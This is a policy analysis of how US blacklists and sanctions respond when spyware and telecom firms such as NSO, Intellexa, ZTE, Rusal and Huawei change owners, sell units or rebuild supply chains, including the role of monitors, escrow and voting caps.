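The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concluded with high confidence that someone used Pegasus in 2026, after the Americans had bought NSO, to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. He is the kind of person BIS was worried about in 2021. Investigations led by the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, found that attackers had targeted at least 14 people in the country with advanced spyware in the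 run-up to the March 2026 local elections, though not all of the attacks involved Pegasus.

Abuses in one country don't show how NSO behaves everywhere. The customer may have signed its contract years before Simonds arrived, and NSO may have turned away other governments since. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab had forensically confirmed no other Pegasus infection in 2026 before its Serbian findings. But researchers can only confirm infections on phones they get to examine, so a low count is weak evidence of restraint. NSO is much better placed than researchers to show that abuse has fallen, but it has chosen not to publish the data.

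NSO has long maintained that only its customers operate Pegasus and that its staff have no access to what those customers collect. But on December 2, 2026, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO "had full access" to information that Poland's previous government gathered by spying on the opposition, including Tusk. NSO did not respond to requests for comment (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*).

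Tusk was a target of that surveillance and a rival of the people who ordered it. The events also took place before the American purchase, so his allegation does not show what NSO's present owners are doing. More useful evidence comes from an Amnesty International adviser, who told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitoring customers' systems. If that is right, NSO could detect and stop at least some misuse, and it has a much weaker defense when it blames its customers.

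So far, NSO has a new owner, a new chairman and a commitment to human rights that nobody outside the company can verify. There is no public evidence that it has given up a product or a group of customers to get off the list.

### Candiru, Intellexa and the problem of names

BIS added Candiru to the Entity List on the same day as NSO and for the same reasons, and Candiru too later changed owners. The legal form of such a sale can matter as much as the buyer. An entry covers the company it names, so it still applies if investors buy that company's shares, as they did at NSO. If they instead move the code, contracts and engineers into a new company, the old entry may cover little more than a shell company until BIS adds the new name. This would be reconstitution, even if the buyers were respectable and had announced the purchase.

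Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware, was harder to target from the start because it operated through several companies. BIS put four of them, based in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia, on the Entity List, according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*. In 2024 the Treasury went further and imposed blocking sanctions on companies and people connected with the group.

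Sanctioning people is a sensible way to deal with companies that re-form after being listed. Someone who leaves a listed company can start another, and BIS has to find the new company before listing it. But when the Treasury blocks a person, the 50 percent rule extends the freeze to any new company in which that person owns at least half. The rule is less effective against people who work for a company without owning it, or who put their shares in a relative's name.

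That protection lasts only as long as the person stays on the list. Williams reports in *Intellexa executive delisting as US lifts Predator sanctions* that in late December 2025 the Treasury removed Sara Hamou, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz, three people linked to Intellexa. Any company that was blocked only because one of them owned it would have been released at the same time. Their removal is not evidence that Intellexa reformed, because a person can cut ties with a company that carries on without them.

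Starks reported that a 2025 Amnesty investigation found evidence suggesting Intellexa had kept the ability to enter its customers' Predator systems remotely. NSO and other spyware makers have denied having access to what their customers collect. As at NSO, a new shareholder or an executive's departure would not by itself remove any remote access Intellexa has.

Staff moves between firms make the market hard to police, even when no one is deliberately evading the rules. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) reports that Shalev Hulio, NSO's other co-founder, renounced spyware after the blacklisting but stayed involved in several cybersecurity ventures with former NSO colleagues. That is not wrong in itself, and governments should want spyware engineers to find other work. But the engineers keep their skills, and NSO's listing does not cover people who have left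 the company.

*Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh 2024), a project of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, maps the connections between 435 entities in 42 countries in the spyware market. BIS's entries for NSO, Candiru and Intellexa name six companies. Many of the 435 may have done nothing that would justify a listing, but the comparison still shows why a map of connections is more useful than a list of names. A company can get past a bank's screening software by changing its name, find a more lenient export regulator by moving abroad, or raise money from a new investor when cautious lenders refuse. NSO is a well-documented example only of finding a new investor, since it kept its name and its Israeli headquarters.

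### Why a sale can pass for reform

A sale is an attractive way for a company to show that it has changed. It has a date, officials can check it in a company register, and the new owners can truthfully say that they did not make the old decisions. BIS may remove a company from the Entity List if it no longer poses a significant risk, so a buyer can argue that the risk left with the founders. Dropping a government customer is much harder to prove, and the company loses revenue every year by doing it.

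Investors may also be tempted to buy a listed company as a bet that it will be removed from the list. Suppose, for illustration, that a spyware maker is worth 50 while listed and 250 once removed. Each percentage point added to the chance of removal is then worth 2 to its owner. A lobbying campaign that costs 2 is worthwhile if it raises the chance by more than one point, while giving up customers worth 40 must raise it by more than 20. An owner who thinks both might work will try lobbying first, and will reform only if officials make it clear that lobbying alone won't succeed.

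Ownership still matters. American investors are easier for US courts and officials to reach than a Luxembourg holding company, and they may have other businesses to protect. They could decide, roughly as Sandvine's new owners did, that a smaller company with fewer abusive customers would be worth more. But Sandvine could still sell to ordinary customers, whereas every government that buys Pegasus acquires the power that BIS objected to.

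American ownership could even enlarge the market. NSO has tried to sell to police departments in American cities, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press that warned against the sale going ahead without new safeguards. Scott-Railton told reporters that he feared a "silent spyware epidemic" if American police forces adopted Pegasus. An Entity List designation doesn't prohibit imports, so removing NSO from the list would not authorize such sales, but it would take away much of the stigma that discourages them.

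BIS could avoid rewarding a mere change of owner by telling NSO what else it expects. It could ask NSO for a list of governments that have lost access to Pegasus, an outside audit of how the company investigates misuse, and proof that it can disable the spyware when a customer breaks the rules. Because removal from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote, any department on the committee could insist on these conditions.

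## What happened when Washington wrote the new terms itself?

In 2018 American officials negotiated detailed written conditions with two companies far larger than Sandvine or NSO. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, had to replace its leaders and accept a compliance coordinator chosen by the Commerce Department. En+, a Russian energy and metals group, had to cut the stake of its main owner, Oleg Deripaska, and end his control of its aluminum company, Rusal. Rusal's case is the template for getting off a blacklist by changing ownership, and a technology company with a sanctioned owner would probably have to do something similar.

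### How ZTE lost its suppliers

ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiring to export American goods to Iran illegally, obstructing justice and lying to federal agents. In a parallel settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it admitted 380 violations, including 96 attempts to obstruct the investigation. According to BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE formed a "Contract Data Induction Team" in early 2016 to destroy or sanitize records of its recent business with Iran. Team members had to sign nondisclosure agreements with a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000.

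ZTE paid $892 million to settle the case. BIS imposed a further $300 million fine and a seven-year denial order but suspended both unless ZTE broke the terms. The criminal court put the company on probation for three years, with an independent monitor to review its export compliance.

This arrangement lasted about a year before it broke down over staff discipline. In two letters, one sent before the settlement and one after, ZTE told officials it had punished or would punish 39 employees involved in the violations. In February 2018 BIS asked for details, including those employees' pay. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand until after BIS asked, and that all but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

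In its plea for leniency, ZTE asked why it would risk a fine and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some reprimands and cutting some bonuses. BIS treated the question as a delaying tactic, but there are plausible answers. Perhaps ZTE did not expect anyone to check. The managers who approved the bonuses also probably would not have had to pay the fine themselves, and if so, a threat to the company would have done little to deter them.

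BIS concluded that another $300 million in penalties was unlikely to make ZTE truthful, since $892 million had not. On April 15, 2018, it activated the whole denial order. ZTE depended on American chips, software and components, and in early May, about three weeks later, it announced that its main operations had stopped. Sandvine, by contrast, was still trying to build equipment six months after its listing.

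### The price of getting them back

On May 13, President Donald Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, announced that he and President Xi Jinping were working together to get ZTE "back into business, fast," and complained of "too many jobs in China lost." He acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). The White House trade adviser Peter Navarro later described the decision to lift the ban as a personal favor to Xi, The Express Tribune reported.

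ZTE and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) signed the *Superseding Settlement Agreement* less than four weeks after Trump's announcement. It required ZTE to pay $1 billion within 60 days and place another $400 million in escrow at an American bank. BIS can take all or part of the escrow if ZTE breaks the terms within ten years. If ZTE complies throughout, it does not have to pay the $400 million.

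The company had 30 days to replace the entire boards of ZTE Corporation and its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun, and to dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or above, along with any other executive responsible for the violations or the false statements. No part of the group could rehire them without an exemption from BIS. These terms fit the earlier failure better than another fine did, because they put managers' own jobs at stake.

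ZTE also had to tell BIS how much of the company the Chinese government owned, but it did not have to change that ownership. It agreed to let American officials check where controlled goods ended up in China, outside the two governments' usual understanding on such visits. If ZTE sells itself or a division that handles controlled goods, it must write the same obligations into the contract. That clause is a sensible precaution against the business escaping the terms by moving to a new owner.

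BIS backed these terms with a new denial order, this time for ten years. It suspended the order for a ten-year probation period but can activate it if ZTE breaks the terms, and ZTE gave up any right to appeal such a decision.

Fortune reported in June that the Senate had moved to block the settlement, but the Bureau of Industry and Security lifted the seven-year ban on July 13, three months after imposing it. The bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) gives only two reasons, ZTE's payment of the $1 billion and its compliance with the escrow requirements.

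Trump's intervention probably explains why the ban was lifted so quickly better than it explains the terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) called the penalties and compliance measures the toughest ever imposed in such a case, and they were tougher than those of 2017. But ZTE got its suppliers back before anyone could tell whether its new leaders behaved differently from the old ones. ZTE at least accepted outside supervision, whereas its larger rival Huawei fought charges over Iran and other matters until a jury convicted it in November 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026).

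### What the monitors found

ZTE had two compliance monitors, outsiders whom it had to pay to examine it on the government's behalf. The first came from the criminal case. Torres Trade Law's *ZTE's Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close* called this the largest criminal monitorship in US history. The second was the special compliance coordinator from the 2018 agreement, whom BIS selects and only BIS can remove.

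The coordinator reports equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board, every three months in the first year and at least twice a year after that. Under the agreement, the coordinator is expected to have a staff of at least six and has access to all employees, records and computer systems relevant to export compliance. ZTE may not withhold any of these by claiming attorney-client privilege. It also may not hire the coordinator or the coordinator's staff until five years after the order ends, so that they aren't tempted to go easy on the company in the hope of a job there.

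The court sealed much of the ZTE case, so most of what outsiders know about the results comes from one document, *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. In October 2018, Judge Ed Kinkeade found that ZTE's false statements violated its probation and extended it by two years, to March 2022. ZTE cooperated better for a while, but its cooperation declined around March 2021, when a grand jury indicted Jianjun Yu, who had directed its research laboratory in New Jersey, for conspiracy to commit visa fraud.

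According to the indictment, Yu brought Chinese scientists into the country on visas that required them to work at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. Door records showed that they were rarely or never in the laboratory there, and ZTE was paying for apartments near its own laboratory, more than 850 miles away. ZTE argued that the university had filled out the forms and that a parent company wasn't responsible for its subsidiary. Kinkeade rejected both arguments and found that the allegation was more likely than not true, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

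Kinkeade nevertheless let the probation end. ZTE had new management and a better export compliance program, and most of the conduct was more than three years old. He also wasn't sure what else he could do. ZTE had already paid the maximum fine and served five years of probation, which may be the legal limit even for a company that violates its probation. He complained that this left a corporate offender with "little to no incentive to comply or cooperate" and said he had seen some of that attitude in ZTE during the final year.

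The visa case had little to do with export controls. Three of the monitor's other concerns were closer to the original crime: ZTE had not set up compliance programs at every subsidiary and affiliate, had not corrected improper exports of controlled items, and relied on compliance software that was flawed or untested. The Justice Department told the court that it was not in a position to prove these violations because the area of law was complicated, and that Commerce's coordinator was the right person to review them. Because a monitor can't punish violations, a company loses little from a finding that prosecutors won't take to court.

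The change of leadership was also less complete than it looked. Kinkeade wrote that the departing executives had chosen their own successors. He also wrote that, according to the monitor, many of the dismissed executives were still involved in ZTE's subsidiaries and affiliates. The 2018 agreement barred the group from rehiring them, and the court did not say whether BIS had granted exemptions, ZTE had broken the terms, or the executives had found roles that the ban did not cover.

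The supervision still had some effect. ZTE's compliance program was "effectively nonexistent" when the court first sentenced the company. By 2022 the parent company and every subsidiary it controlled had one, although Kinkeade doubted how well they worked. He gave the monitor most of the credit and said that ZTE had complied "sometimes."

In a letter to the Commerce and Justice Departments, then-Senator Marco Rubio (2022) objected that ZTE had won looser oversight despite breaking its promises, and asked Commerce to consider adding it to the Entity List. ZTE did remain under some oversight, because the coordinator still had six years to serve.

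The next serious allegation was bribery. Freifeld and Lynch (2025), in *Exclusive-China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US*, reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials to win contracts in South America and elsewhere. Their sources said ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle, about as much as its entire 2024 profit, and that Commerce was reviewing whether the company had violated the 2018 agreement. ZTE said it had a zero-tolerance policy toward corruption. The most recent alleged act dates from 2018, so the case is better evidence about the old management than the new one. There was no public sign of a settlement by early December 2026.

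ZTE has kept its American suppliers and may gain a more valuable one. In July 2026 The Standard's *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips* reported that ZTE had permission to buy the H200, a powerful AI chip. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200 AI* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that Beijing would still have the final say. BIS can revoke ZTE's licenses if the company violates its probation, so officials now have another permission they can withdraw. Other agencies still distrust ZTE. Weeks earlier, the US telecommunications regulator had moved to extend its import ban to older ZTE equipment, according to *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026).

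### How Rusal was cut loose from its owner

The United States sanctioned Rusal because of its owner. In April 2018 OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, imposed blocking sanctions on Deripaska, a Russian billionaire with close ties to the Kremlin, and on companies he owned or controlled. They included En+, in which he held about 70 percent, and two businesses under En+, Rusal and the power company EuroSibEnergo. He directly owned only 0.01 percent of Rusal, which OFAC sanctioned because En+ owned or controlled it.

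Rusal was also the world's second-largest aluminum producer. The price of aluminum soared in the following weeks, and Rusal's subsidiaries in countries including the United States, Ireland, Sweden and Jamaica faced closure. OFAC kept them open with general licenses, which let anyone do specified kinds of business with a sanctioned company. These licenses reduced the harm to the market, according to *OFAC Announces Intent to Terminate Sanctions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

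The three companies petitioned for release and negotiated with OFAC for eight months. In a December 2018 letter to the Senate majority leader, OFAC described the resulting "Terms of Removal." Deripaska's stake in En+ would fall to 44.95 percent and could never rise. The Russian state bank VTB would take shares he had pledged as collateral, the Swiss commodities company Glencore would exchange its Rusal shares for a stake in En+, and Deripaska would donate another block of shares to a charitable foundation. He would receive no cash for any of this, and his future dividends would go into a frozen account.

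Reducing Deripaska's stake below half was not enough to free the companies, because OFAC had listed them by name as well as blocking him. It also might not have ended his control, since someone with 44.95 percent of the shares can win most votes if the other shareholders are divided or friendly. OFAC therefore capped his votes at 35 percent and required a trust to cast the rest the same way as the majority of the other shareholders.

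The cap roughly triples the support Deripaska needs from the other shareholders, who own 55.05 percent of En+. If every share is voted, he needs 15 percentage points from them to reach half, or about 27 percent of their shares, instead of 5.05 points, or about 9 percent. He could still get that much if some of those shareholders are friends or relatives. OFAC identified several who were, and En+ agreed to hand their voting rights to an independent third party. VTB had to give up the votes on its new shares in the same way.

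The terms also changed the boards. Eight of En+'s twelve directors had to be independent of Deripaska, up from three, and half of the board would be American or British. He could nominate the other four, but they could not sit on the audit or nominations committees. Rusal's board went from six independent directors out of eighteen to eight out of fourteen, and its chairman, Matthias Warnig, had to leave. OFAC vetted the directors.

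The companies must certify to OFAC every month that they are complying with the terms. En+ and Rusal also send it their board minutes, quarterly reports and audits of any dealings with Deripaska. OFAC did not ask Rusal to stop selling anything, leave any country or make its products differently. ZTE's agreement is almost the reverse, imposing detailed rules on the company's conduct but none on its owners.

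### Did Deripaska's influence end?

Many members of Congress did not believe it would. In January 2019 the House of Representatives voted by a wide margin to keep the sanctions, but a similar resolution in the Senate fell just short of the 60 votes it needed. OFAC removed the three companies from its list on January 27, "despite continuing criticism," as Thompson Hine (2019) put it.

There was good reason for doubt, because Deripaska remained by far the most important individual shareholder and some of his shares had gone to a bank that the Russian government controls. BOFIT (2019), a review from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, observed that the sale had little effect on the Russian government's ties to the companies. That is a fair criticism of the sanctions as a measure against the Kremlin, but OFAC had defined its aim more narrowly as ending Deripaska's ownership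 and control.

By that narrower standard, the formal changes were substantial. En+ Group described its release as conditional on a list of changes that began with the end of Deripaska's control, so the companies could not just promise to restructure later, as Sandvine did with its exit from Egypt. Shareholdings and board seats are also fairly easy to verify, but informal influence is much harder to detect because a large shareholder can phone a manager without leaving a trace in the board minutes.

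Public evidence does not settle whether Deripaska's influence ended in practice. The certifications go to the OFAC office that prepares sanctions cases, and outsiders cannot read them. Even years without a new listing would show only that OFAC had found no serious breach, or had found one and decided not to act. The agreement also lasts only as long as Deripaska himself is under sanctions, so if OFAC lifted them, perhaps in a wider bargain with Russia, the limits on his votes would end.

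Rusal's customers came back more easily than Sandvine's. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2019), the London Metal Exchange responded to Rusal's removal from the sanctions list by lifting its suspension on storing the company's metal in approved warehouses. Aluminum is a standard commodity, so buyers don't need to trust the producer to supply updates and spare parts for years.

### Could officials carry out their threats?

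A suspended penalty deters a company only if the company expects officials to discover a breach and act on it. Suppose a new ban would cost ZTE 100, officials have a 30 percent chance of discovering a breach, and they would impose the ban half the time they discovered one. The expected cost of a breach is 100 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 15. A good monitor might double the chance of discovery and raise the expected cost to 30. But if Trump's rescue persuaded ZTE that officials would impose the ban only a quarter of the time, the expected cost would fall back to 15, and ZTE would be no more deterred than it was without the monitor.

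The real numbers are unknown, but the 2022 ruling suggests the problem is real. The 2018 agreement required ZTE to comply with its plea agreement, which prohibited further felonies. The visa scheme continued after ZTE signed, with payments into 2019, so Kinkeade's finding seems to have given BIS grounds to act. There is no public sign that BIS took any of the escrow or reimposed the ban. It may have had good reasons, since a ban that can shut down one of the world's largest telecommunications companies within weeks is far out of proportion to visa fraud.

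This is why the escrow is useful. BIS can take $10 million for a late audit or $100 million for a bad shipment without cutting telephone networks off from their supplier. Because officials are more willing to use these smaller penalties than a devastating one, the smaller penalties may do more to change a company.

OFAC reserved the right to relist any of the three companies, but it has no escrow to draw on. Relisting En+ would also block Rusal under the 50 percent rule, because En+ was to keep 56.88 percent of it. That might shock the aluminum market again. OFAC could more narrowly sanction an "independent" director who secretly acts for Deripaska. That threat is more believable because it would hurt the director badly while barely affecting aluminum buyers.

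In both cases, some of the harm fell on people outside the dispute, which weakened Washington's bargaining position. But OFAC handled this better than the White House did. It licensed the business that Rusal's plants and customers most needed, which reduced the pressure for a quick settlement while keeping the companies on the list. It had eight months to negotiate over votes, directors and audits. Trump publicly promised to get ZTE back into business before BIS had agreed on any terms, so the company had reason to think it would probably be released whatever it offered.

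## How did Huawei change when no release was on offer?

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, has been on the Entity List since May 2019. ZTE got its American suppliers back within three months by accepting Washington's terms, but officials have never publicly offered Huawei a similar deal. Huawei sold businesses that could not get the parts they needed and rebuilt much of the rest around its own technology and Chinese suppliers.

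### Why reform would not have been enough

In 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates, requiring a license for everything subject to US export rules, with a presumption of denial. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) justified the listing by citing an indictment that accused Huawei of illegally supplying American goods, technology and banking services to Iran and of obstructing the enforcement of sanctions. BIS included the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to evade the restrictions. It listed 46 more in August 2019 and another 38 a year later, most of them cloud computing units.

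A company accused of these offenses could in principle settle as ZTE did. But in public, American officials worried mostly about Huawei's network equipment. They warned that Chinese authorities could use it to spy on or disrupt communications. Huawei rejected that concern but also had no obvious way to resolve it, because it was about the Chinese government's power, which Huawei could not change by replacing its board or leaving a few markets.

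Huawei therefore had reason to think its chance of release was close to zero, so investing in adapting to the listing made more sense than investing in reform. The politics have not improved since. In March 2026 the leaders of a congressional committee asked the administration to restrict Huawei's American research unit as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Urge US Agencies to Rein In Huawei’s American Unit* (2026). BIS cannot put a US company on the Entity List, so officials would have to use other powers.

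BIS softened the listing at first, mainly for the benefit of Huawei's customers. A temporary license let companies maintain existing Huawei networks, support Huawei phones and share information about security flaws. One trade group told BIS that up to a quarter of America's rural carriers used Huawei equipment. The license expired in August 2020, and BIS kept only the part on security research.

### How the rules reached chips made abroad

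The listing also left a large gap, because US export rules ordinarily cover only American goods and foreign goods with enough American content. Huawei designed many of its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and had the most advanced ones made in Taiwan. If those chips contained nothing American, as might be the case, the factory could send them to Huawei without a license.

BIS closed the gap with the foreign direct product rule, under which it can claim jurisdiction over an item made abroad because American technology was used to make it. Advanced chip factories depend on American equipment, and chip designers depend on American software.

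Suppose a chipmaker in Taiwan gets an order for phone chips. It needs a license from BIS if two conditions are met. The first is that the chips are a direct product of certain American technology or software, or are made on a production line whose major equipment is such a product. The second is that the chipmaker knows the chips will end up in something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or knows that Huawei is a party to the sale. The rule applies even if the chips contain no American parts and never enter the United States.

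The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the rule for Huawei in two stages. The May 2020 version covered only items that Huawei or its listed affiliates helped design or produce, so Huawei could still buy another company's chip from the same factory. In August BIS removed that condition. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) applies the control to a factory's output "no matter from whose design". BIS agreed to consider license applications case by case if the items could support only 4G or older equipment, and would presumptively deny the rest.

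The 2020 rule probably harmed Huawei more than the original listing. Huawei's revenue rose to a record in 2020, when it could still draw on stockpiled chips, and fell 29 percent in 2021. The rule also gave China a new reason to replace American technology further up the supply chain. Huawei had needed chips that were not American since 2019, and after 2020 those chips also had to be made without American machines, unless a manufacturer was willing to ignore the rule.

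### Selling Honor to save it

Honor was Huawei's brand of cheap and mid-priced phones for young people, and it sold more than 70 million a year. On November 17, 2020, three months after BIS tightened the rule, Huawei announced it was selling the whole business to a new company, Shenzhen Zhixin. Huawei's *Statement* (2020) blamed the sale on a "persistent unavailability of technical elements" needed for its phones. It said that more than 30 of Honor's agents and dealers had proposed the purchase, and that Huawei would keep no shares and have no say in management.

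The buyers included state-linked investors as well as dealers. Two investors closely linked to Shenzhen's city government had set up the purchasing company seven weeks before the sale was announced, according to *Huawei, HONOR, and China’s Evolving State Capitalist Tool Kit*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. On the day of the announcement, the main owner sold its 98.6 percent stake to three investment vehicles that mixed private and state money. A state-owned fund manager held a quarter of a percent or less in some of the investors, but as managing partner it could direct the other partners' money. The rumored price was $15 billion.

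CSIS, a think tank, concluded that the state acted as an "investor of first resort" to rescue Honor. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. CSIS found no explicit order from Beijing, and the size of each new investor's stake was not public. Honor's dealers also had a good commercial reason to save the brand they sold.

The sale restored Honor's supply of parts in about two months. By January 22, 2021, Honor had signed agreements with Intel, Qualcomm, AMD, Micron and Microsoft, among others. Ma (2021) reported in *Honor inks deals with Qualcomm, Intel and Micron* that George Zhao, who had run Honor at Huawei and stayed on as chief executive, said nearly all its suppliers had resumed deliveries. Honor had the same manager and much the same products as before, but it could get parts again because Huawei no longer owned it.

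Members of Congress saw Huawei's sale of Honor as evasion. In a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021), fourteen House Republicans asked Commerce to add Honor to the Entity List. They argued that sending American technology to Honor raised the same concerns under its new, state-backed owners as it had under Huawei. Senator Rubio's office (2021) released a similar letter warning that doing nothing would set a dangerous precedent.

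The agencies could not agree on whether to list Honor. In September 2021 staff at the Pentagon and the Energy Department supported a listing, while staff at Commerce and State opposed it, according to a Washington Post report in Cape Argus' *Former Huawei smartphone unit faces a blacklist* (2021). Opponents had a reasonable case. Honor made phones, which it did not sell in the United States, while American officials were mostly worried about network equipment. Several experts told the Post that a listing was not justified without evidence that Honor was passing chips to Huawei or that Huawei was paying for Honor's purchases.

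The tie left Honor off the list. If BIS had already listed the company, the same split would have kept it there. The question went to political appointees, and there is no public sign that BIS ever listed Honor. Its phones were still using new Qualcomm chips in 2026, according to Gizchina's *Honor*.

Whether leaving Honor unlisted was a mistake depends on what officials wanted from the original listing of Huawei. If they wanted to shrink Huawei, the sale helped. The House letter itself notes that Honor reportedly accounted for a third of the phone chips Huawei imported. Listing Honor would also have shown every other blacklisted company that selling a business doesn't free it, removing a reason to sell. But if officials wanted to keep American chips away from companies close to the Chinese state, the sale defeated that purpose.

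The answer also depends on whether Huawei and Honor really separated. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, called the split a "divorce" and urged Honor to compete using foreign technology while Huawei made do with Chinese technology. CSIS took this to mean that the two would work as a team. Shared purchasing, hidden payments or diverted chips would support that view, but the letters to Commerce contained no evidence of any of these. The two companies do sell to the same customers. Honor reported a 12 percent share of China's phone market in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HONOR Reports 12.04% China Share as Magic9 Series Sales Pass 500,000* (2026).

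In late 2021 Huawei also sold its x86 server business, because it could not build those servers without the type of processor that Intel and AMD make. The business became xFusion, and its buyer was backed by the government of Henan province. Huawei kept the servers that use its own Kunpeng processors. As with Honor, it sold the part that depended most on American suppliers, and public money helped fund the purchase.

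### Rebuilding around its own technology

Phones were the hardest business to rebuild, because Huawei had lost both its best chips and Google's apps. It returned to the premium market in 2023 with the Mate 60, whose advanced processor was made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which was itself on the Entity List. Fortune (2025) reported that the Chinese-made chip surprised American officials. In the third quarter of 2026, Huawei's phone shipments grew while the Chinese market shrank by 15.4 percent, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026).

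Huawei replaced Google's Android with its own operating system, HarmonyOS. TechNode (2026) reported that by the end of 2025 more than 10 million developers had registered to write software for it and more than 36 million devices ran its two latest versions. That is an achievement, but Honor alone used to sell nearly twice that many phones in a year. Huawei also needs app makers abroad, where it has much less to offer them than Google does.

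Huawei's fastest-growing business is supplying software and components to carmakers. Revenue from this business rose by 72 percent in 2025 to 45 billion yuan, though this was still only 5 percent of the company's total, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei FY2025*. Cloud computing revenue fell that year.

Huawei has also tried to build up the companies that supply it. In 2019 it set up an investment arm, Hubble, which has bought stakes in Chinese makers of chip materials, components and equipment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned in 2023 that Huawei was using state funding to build chip plants under other companies' names. If so, some of the restructuring would count as reconstitution, since a factory under an unlisted name could buy equipment that Huawei can't.

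Huawei's annual reports show how long the recovery took. The figures are in billions of yuan; a dollar was worth about seven yuan at the end of 2025.

| Year | Revenue | Net profit | Research and development | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 62.7 | 131.7 | 15.3% |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 64.6 | 141.9 | 15.9% |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 113.7 | 142.7 | 22.4% |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 35.6 | 161.5 | 25.1% |
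| 2023 | 704.2 | 87.0 | 164.7 | 23.4% |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 62.6 | 179.7 | 20.8% |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 68.0 | 192.3 | 21.8% |

Research spending is a better guide to how Huawei changed than profit. It never fell, even when revenue collapsed, and by 2025 it was 46 percent higher than in 2019, while revenue was only 3 percent higher. Profit is a poor guide because Huawei made its largest profit in 2021, its worst year for revenue, largely because it booked gains from selling businesses.

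Huawei's research spending is still rising. In the first half of 2026 its revenue grew by 9.6 percent to 467.8 billion yuan, but its profit fell by 36 percent to 23.8 billion. Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to research, which took 121.4 billion yuan (26 percent of revenue), and to more expensive components. A company with impatient shareholders might not have been able to spend that much on research.

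### The AI chips

Huawei's Ascend chips, which train and run AI models, are the main reason its recovery matters beyond phones. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, David Wang, announced two new ones. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the version for training models is coming three quarters earlier than planned. However, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

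Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best. The company tries to make up for this by connecting many of them into clusters and developing its own memory, as The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) described. Clustering can compensate for weaker chips, but it requires more of them, and Huawei is already short of chips.

Another of Huawei's chairmen, Eric Xu, said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, though Huawei acknowledged that Nvidia's share is hard to measure (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Even if Xu is right, higher sales are weak evidence of quality. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to all of China since 2022. Many of Huawei's customers therefore could not buy the chips they would have preferred.

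### A weaker company or a stronger rival?

The listing probably held Huawei back for years. Its revenue in 2025 was still slightly below the 2020 record. If revenue had grown by just 5 percent a year from 2019, it would have reached about 1,151 billion yuan in 2025, 31 percent more than the actual figure. Huawei also became more dependent on the Chinese market, which supplied about 59 percent of its revenue in 2019 and about 70 percent in 2025. Its sales abroad fell by roughly a quarter over the same period.

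The listing doesn't fully explain that. Several governments excluded Huawei from their 5G networks for security reasons, and they might have done so without the listing. Telecommunications companies also buy less equipment once they have finished building a new network.

Others argue that the listing created a stronger competitor. Huawei now has its own operating system, gets advanced chips from Chinese factories, and is seeking customers for its AI chips in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. Before 2019 it was one of the world's largest buyers of American chips. American suppliers lost that revenue, and Washington lost most of the leverage those sales gave it.

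But Huawei was designing chips long before BIS listed it. HiSilicon, its chip design subsidiary, is one of the affiliates named in the original 2019 rule, and the Chinese government already wanted to depend less on foreign chips. The listing more likely sped up this work than started it. Some of the change also came from the wider controls rather than the listing. The Entity List cut off Huawei's supplies, while the restrictions on Nvidia gave Ascend a large market with a weakened competitor. If the United States had listed Huawei but let Nvidia sell freely in China, Ascend would probably be a much smaller business.

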